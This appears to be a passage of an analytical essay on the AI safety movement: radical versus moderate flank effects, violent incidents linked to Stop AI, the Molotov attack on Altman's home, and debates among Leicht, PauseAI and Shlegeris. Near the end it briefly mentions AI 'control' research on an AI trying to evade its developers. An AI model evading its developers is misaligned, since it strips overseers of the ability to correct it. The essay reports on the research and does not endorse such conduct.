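In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

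PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence and the law. But PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI was now denouncing. An outsider who learned this might have been unsure how separate the groups were, as with the anti-fracking moderates whose group had once included the radicals.

The Center for AI Safety had faced a smaller version of the problem earlier that year. It hired the podcast host John Sherman to direct its public engagement, then parted with him when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the danger. The Center depended on signatures from professors and chief executives, and it evidently thought the association would harm it.

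### The attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis and that the case was at most a property crime. In July, a judge set the date of a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

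The suspect had written about the danger AI posed to humanity and had posted in the online communities of both PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and never held a role or attended an event. A moderator had warned him about one message, which The Decoder (2026) quotes as "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

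Both groups condemned the attack. The head of the Future of Life Institute also condemned it, in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. This kind of distancing helped moderates in the Austrian experiment.

It didn't stop people from blaming the movement's ideas. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called for reflection on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic claims could radicalize anxious young followers even without an explicit call for violence, and named Yudkowsky's book as an example. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences.

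Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". Wolfe softened the criticism of Lehane after reading the full interview. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

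These reactions show a limit to distancing that the experiments don't cover. A moderate climate group can reject stone-throwing and keep its beliefs about the climate, because most of its audience already accepts them. In the case of AI risk, critics blame the belief itself for violence. Someone who warns that AI may kill everyone can condemn violence, but can't disown the idea that allegedly inspired it without giving up the warning. Critics can make the same charge against Russell and Hinton, who express themselves more cautiously than Yudkowsky.

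The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam was more hopeful. He told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible, and that this movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticized its fringe. The first claim is true of some movements, but in the experiments the gain was small at best, and McAdam was speaking within days of the attack. In the following months the protests grew and more prominent academics signed radical statements, so the attack didn't destroy the movement. AI was also advancing quickly, which could have increased concern despite the attack.

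Companies may also respond to radicals in ways that affect peaceful groups. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. If a company's security staff treat everyone who opposes it as a possible threat, the radicals' actions harm moderates too, much as an armed group harms unarmed movements by giving the government an excuse for repression.

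### Leicht's case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht predicted guilt by association in September 2025, two months before the OpenAI lockdown. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* accepts that activists can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but calls this "very unlikely" in AI safety. Leicht argues that campaigners and policy organizations probably share funders, so an opponent can connect them by tracing their funding. He also argues that few people know the subject well, so the most visible protest will shape what everyone else thinks of it.

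Some evidence supports the claim about money. According to Goldman, the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. The institute also organized the Puerto Rico conference, published the pause letter and works with eminent scientists. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch the field's funding and readily dismiss advice they can trace to its major donors.

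But campaigners and moderates don't all depend on the same donors. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its strategy to criticizing Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety. PauseAI's international organization says it has operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, about 0.3 percent of what Coefficient Giving has put into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Even with budgets that small, opponents can still link moderates to campaigners if they find one embarrassing grant.

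An invented example shows how much depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. Suppose that campaigners raise support for moderates by 0.14 standard deviations among people who see the difference, as in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, and lower it by 0.28 among people who don't. If a share q of the audience sees the difference, the moderates break even when

0.14q = 0.28(1 − q),

which gives q = 2/3. Campaigners would then help only if more than two-thirds of the audience could distinguish them from moderates. If the gain and the loss were the same size, half would be enough. Nobody has measured either the loss or q for AI risk, but PauseAI and PauseAI US have trouble convincing even well-informed people that they are different organizations.

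Leicht also objects, apart from any flank effect, that a movement could make existing public support less useful. In 2025 Congress considered stopping American states from regulating AI, and 99 senators voted to remove the proposal. Leicht thinks public opposition persuaded senators because it looked genuine. If funders had already been organizing that opposition, supporters of the proposal could have called it fake.

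Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep asking for the right things. Useful AI policies change as the technology does, and a movement that had committed to a pause at GPT-4's level would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths fall, but extinction risk has no such visible measure, so a movement has no agreed reason to change course. More popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, could then take it over.

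Leicht instead proposes a variety of narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists worried about copyright or young people worried about abusive images. These groups could support regulation without being identified mainly with AI safety, so their mistakes would do less harm to safety organizations.

### PauseAI's answer

PauseAI's leaders, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, set out the opposing case in 2026. They argue mainly that good policy advice fails because politicians have no reason to act on it. They describe a conference at the European Parliament where a member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but said she needed more public support. An AI company can keep lobbying for years after a single expert briefing. A politician who hears regularly from constituents has a reason to resist that lobbying and can justify doing so to colleagues.

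In this division of labor, experts supply proposals and PauseAI supplies constituents. Da Rui and Fournes borrow four roles from the activist Bill Moyer: citizens who make a concern look normal, rebels who force it onto the agenda, reformers who work inside institutions, and "change agents" who organize the public. They place PauseAI among the change agents, and their plan does not use the contrast effect. They also reject any association with rebels who might turn violent.

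They also argue that a movement has to exist before it is needed. A serious AI accident might make politicians willing to act, but only for a few weeks, and nobody can recruit and train thousands of organizers in that time. Concern about AI is already growing. They expect that if no group focused on catastrophic risk is ready to organize the people who are worried, angrier or less focused groups will.

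Recent failures of milder politics give this argument some support, but moderates have also had some success. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Several AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some activists concluded that the companies would fight any meaningful rule, and that moderates therefore gained nothing by asking for little. But the next year Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which made large developers publish their safety frameworks, so the veto didn't show that moderate requests were hopeless. SB 1047 may even have made SB 53 easier to accept by demanding more, although both bills came from moderates.

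The Bricmont story is weaker evidence than it seems, because a politician who doesn't want to act can politely tell campaigners to come back with more supporters. The best test would be to compare politicians who hear from organized constituents with similar politicians who don't, and see whether the first group later does more. PauseAI's chapters sometimes report meetings and signatures, such as those of 60 British politicians on a letter to Hassabis, but these don't show what the same politicians would have done otherwise.

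PauseAI's leaders partly agree with Leicht about changing demands. They call a pause a means to an end and say they would support a better policy if one appeared. They also say that a movement needs one clear demand and can't rally behind a carefully qualified list. Thousands of volunteers who joined to demand a pause probably wouldn't switch easily to a different demand.

The movement also risks being taken over by other causes. One of PauseAI's Australian organizers estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. A participant in the February march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. On December 5, Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience, led its own march to Downing Street, which combined calls for AI regulation with opposition to new data centers. For moderates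 who want people to take extinction seriously, a larger movement against AI may make that concern less visible.

A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety center, said that PauseAI France had publicly challenged prominent skeptics in ways that would have been difficult for a group like CeSIA, and called the two approaches complementary. This is one of the few concrete reports of campaigners helping in a way that moderates couldn't easily. The same person noted that the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. That could mean that people agree with PauseAI's demand and avoid its name. But the institute had more money and better contacts, which could also explain the difference.

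Both sides agree that politicians respond to public concern. They disagree about whether organizing that concern makes it more convincing or makes it look manufactured. The answer probably varies by country. Leicht's worry seems more justified in the United States, where officials are already looking for links to wealthy donors, and less so in a country such as Australia, where a politician's staff told one PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

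### Shlegeris and the thinking of moderates

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood Research, claims that working as a moderate is better for one's thinking than working as a radical. By radicals he means people who want costly restrictions on AI, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI. By moderates he means people like himself who look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt.

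Shlegeris bases the argument on a difference in audience. He tries to persuade staff at AI companies, who know the technology and will notice a mistake. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and give it little attention. An activist can therefore repeat a bad argument for years without hearing the best objection to it, while learning a lot about which slogans work. Shlegeris doesn't think this proves that moderates have the right strategy, and he thinks working inside an AI company also carries serious risks for a person's judgment.

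Yudkowsky replied that moderates are people whom others have selected for holding moderate-sounding beliefs, so feedback from sensible colleagues can lead them all to the same mistake. His main example was a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that estimated when AI would transform the world. The report compared the computation needed to train such an AI with what biological brains use, and its median estimate was around 2050, which now looks much too late given progress since then. Yudkowsky also cited a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent.

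Defenders of the reports pointed out that Yudkowsky had misdated one and misdescribed a step in the other. He had presented a probability about incentives to build a specific kind of AI as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents at all. These errors are a small example of Shlegeris's point about careless radicals, and the 2050 estimate is a larger example of Yudkowsky's. Two examples picked by one side can't show which group is usually more accurate. That would require predictions recorded in advance from many people in both groups.

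Other critics pointed out that well-informed feedback can still be biased. Someone who spends years with friendly people at AI companies will find it harder to conclude that those people are doing something terrible. Company staff can correct a technical error, but they are poorly placed to say that their company shouldn't exist. Moderates also choose questions that have clearer answers. It is easier to check whether a monitoring method works than whether governments could enforce a worldwide ban, but this doesn't make the ban less important.

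Both sides may be right about different questions. AI staff are good judges of how a safety measure would work but poor judges of whether AI development should stop, and the reverse may be true of people with no ties to the industry. This supports a division of labor if the two groups read and correct each other's work. A division of labor also fits the evidence that machine-learning researchers prefer technical texts by people in their own field, since moderates who have tested their arguments on company staff should be better at persuading them.

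Shlegeris does report some success. He says AI companies are researching "control", meaning ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to evade its developers, and plan to adopt it to some extent. Radicals could help him if companies accepted cheap measures to avoid expensive ones, as the firms did in Baron, Neale and Rao's model. But in that model the moderate's gain depends on how much harm the radical can threaten. A thousand protesters in London pose little threat to a large AI company. A credible prospect of strict legislation would threaten it much more, so campaigners would probably have to win over politicians before they improved Shlegeris's bargaining position.

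### Professors with radical demands

In 2015 it was reasonable to guess that a professor worried about AI risk was a moderate, but it no longer is. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

This went well beyond the six-month pause proposed in the earlier letter, because a ban that depends on scientific consensus could last for decades. Hinton, who hadn't signed the pause letter, was now asking for something close to what Yudkowsky had demanded in *Time*. The two still differed in how certain they were of disaster and how they talked about enforcement.

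Academics have also moved closer to the protesters. David Krueger, the Montreal professor who had complained about the subculture's reputation, founded Evitable to organize the public against large-scale risks from AI. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Evitable as a partner in an American walkout on October 20, 2026, alongside the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters that day who wanted action from Congress and a freeze on rapid AI development.

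The next month the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the center's 2023 statement. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using a reputation for safety to gain money and influence. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Fields medalist Peter Scholze. Soares of MIRI and Bill McKibben, who had led the campaign for fossil fuel divestment, also signed.

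Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, say that the Center for AI Safety led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the Center "joined" the coalition. The two accounts give different impressions of whether the Center persuaded the coalition's Nobel laureates or they persuaded the Center, which matters if the Center's own credibility is at stake.

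The statement is more radical in its target than in its demands. It rejects Anthropic's plans but asks for no pause, treaty or law. This is probably why Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, signed it even though he wants AI to advance faster. Constantin (2026) notes the same mixture of signers in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Many of the most eminent signers work outside AI, so their prizes may impress the public more than they impress AI researchers.

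It had no obvious effect on investors. The next day, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record. The sale doesn't show whether the signers damaged the company's reputation with officials or potential employees, which may have been their aim.

People inside the industry have made similar complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Earlier that year, Anthropic itself had said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. The dispute between radicals and moderates has therefore largely shifted from whether slowing down is reasonable to whether companies should keep building in the meantime, and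 whether anyone should work with them while they do.

These changes make a flank effect harder to define. An official who wants rapid progress may see a ban signed by Hinton as no less radical than one proposed by Yudkowsky. Shlegeris, who works closely with company staff, looks moderate although he came from much the same community as MIRI. A study that labeled the professors as moderates and the old subculture as radicals would now misclassify many people.

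The campaigners may have contributed to this shift by making strong demands more familiar, but the timing suggests their role was limited. Bengio and Russell endorsed a pause before PauseAI existed, and by 2025 AI had become far more capable. Progress in AI better explains why leading scientists asked for more. Campaigners could have had more influence on people who joined later, especially politicians and organizations that had never worked on AI.

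### What have polls measured?

Several polls show public unease about AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 72 percent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. Krištopaitytė reports that 52 percent of Americans worry about AI. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, Americans are mostly pessimistic about nearer problems, such as automation at work and damage to relationships.

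None of these polls measures a flank effect, because they recorded people's views of AI, not of the moderates. The British figure could have risen because people used ChatGPT, read about job losses or heard Hinton on the radio.

A better study could follow the model of the Just Stop Oil survey. A polling company could ask the same people about the campaigners, an established moderate organization, and AI risk, both before and after a planned protest. The walkout on October 20 would have suited such a study because its organizers announced the date in advance. The researchers would need a large sample, because even a week of blocked motorways raised awareness of Just Stop Oil only slightly, and most AI protests have been far smaller.

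Repeating the survey would also test whether the public learns to distinguish between different groups concerned about AI, a point on which Elmore and Leicht disagree. Elmore told Goldman that people currently see these groups as one, but will learn to tell peaceful campaigners from violent individuals as the subject becomes more familiar. Leicht expects publicity about campaigners to define AI safety for people who know little else about it. On Elmore's view, each new incident should harm moderates less as the public learns more, whereas Leicht's view implies that the damage should grow with the movement.
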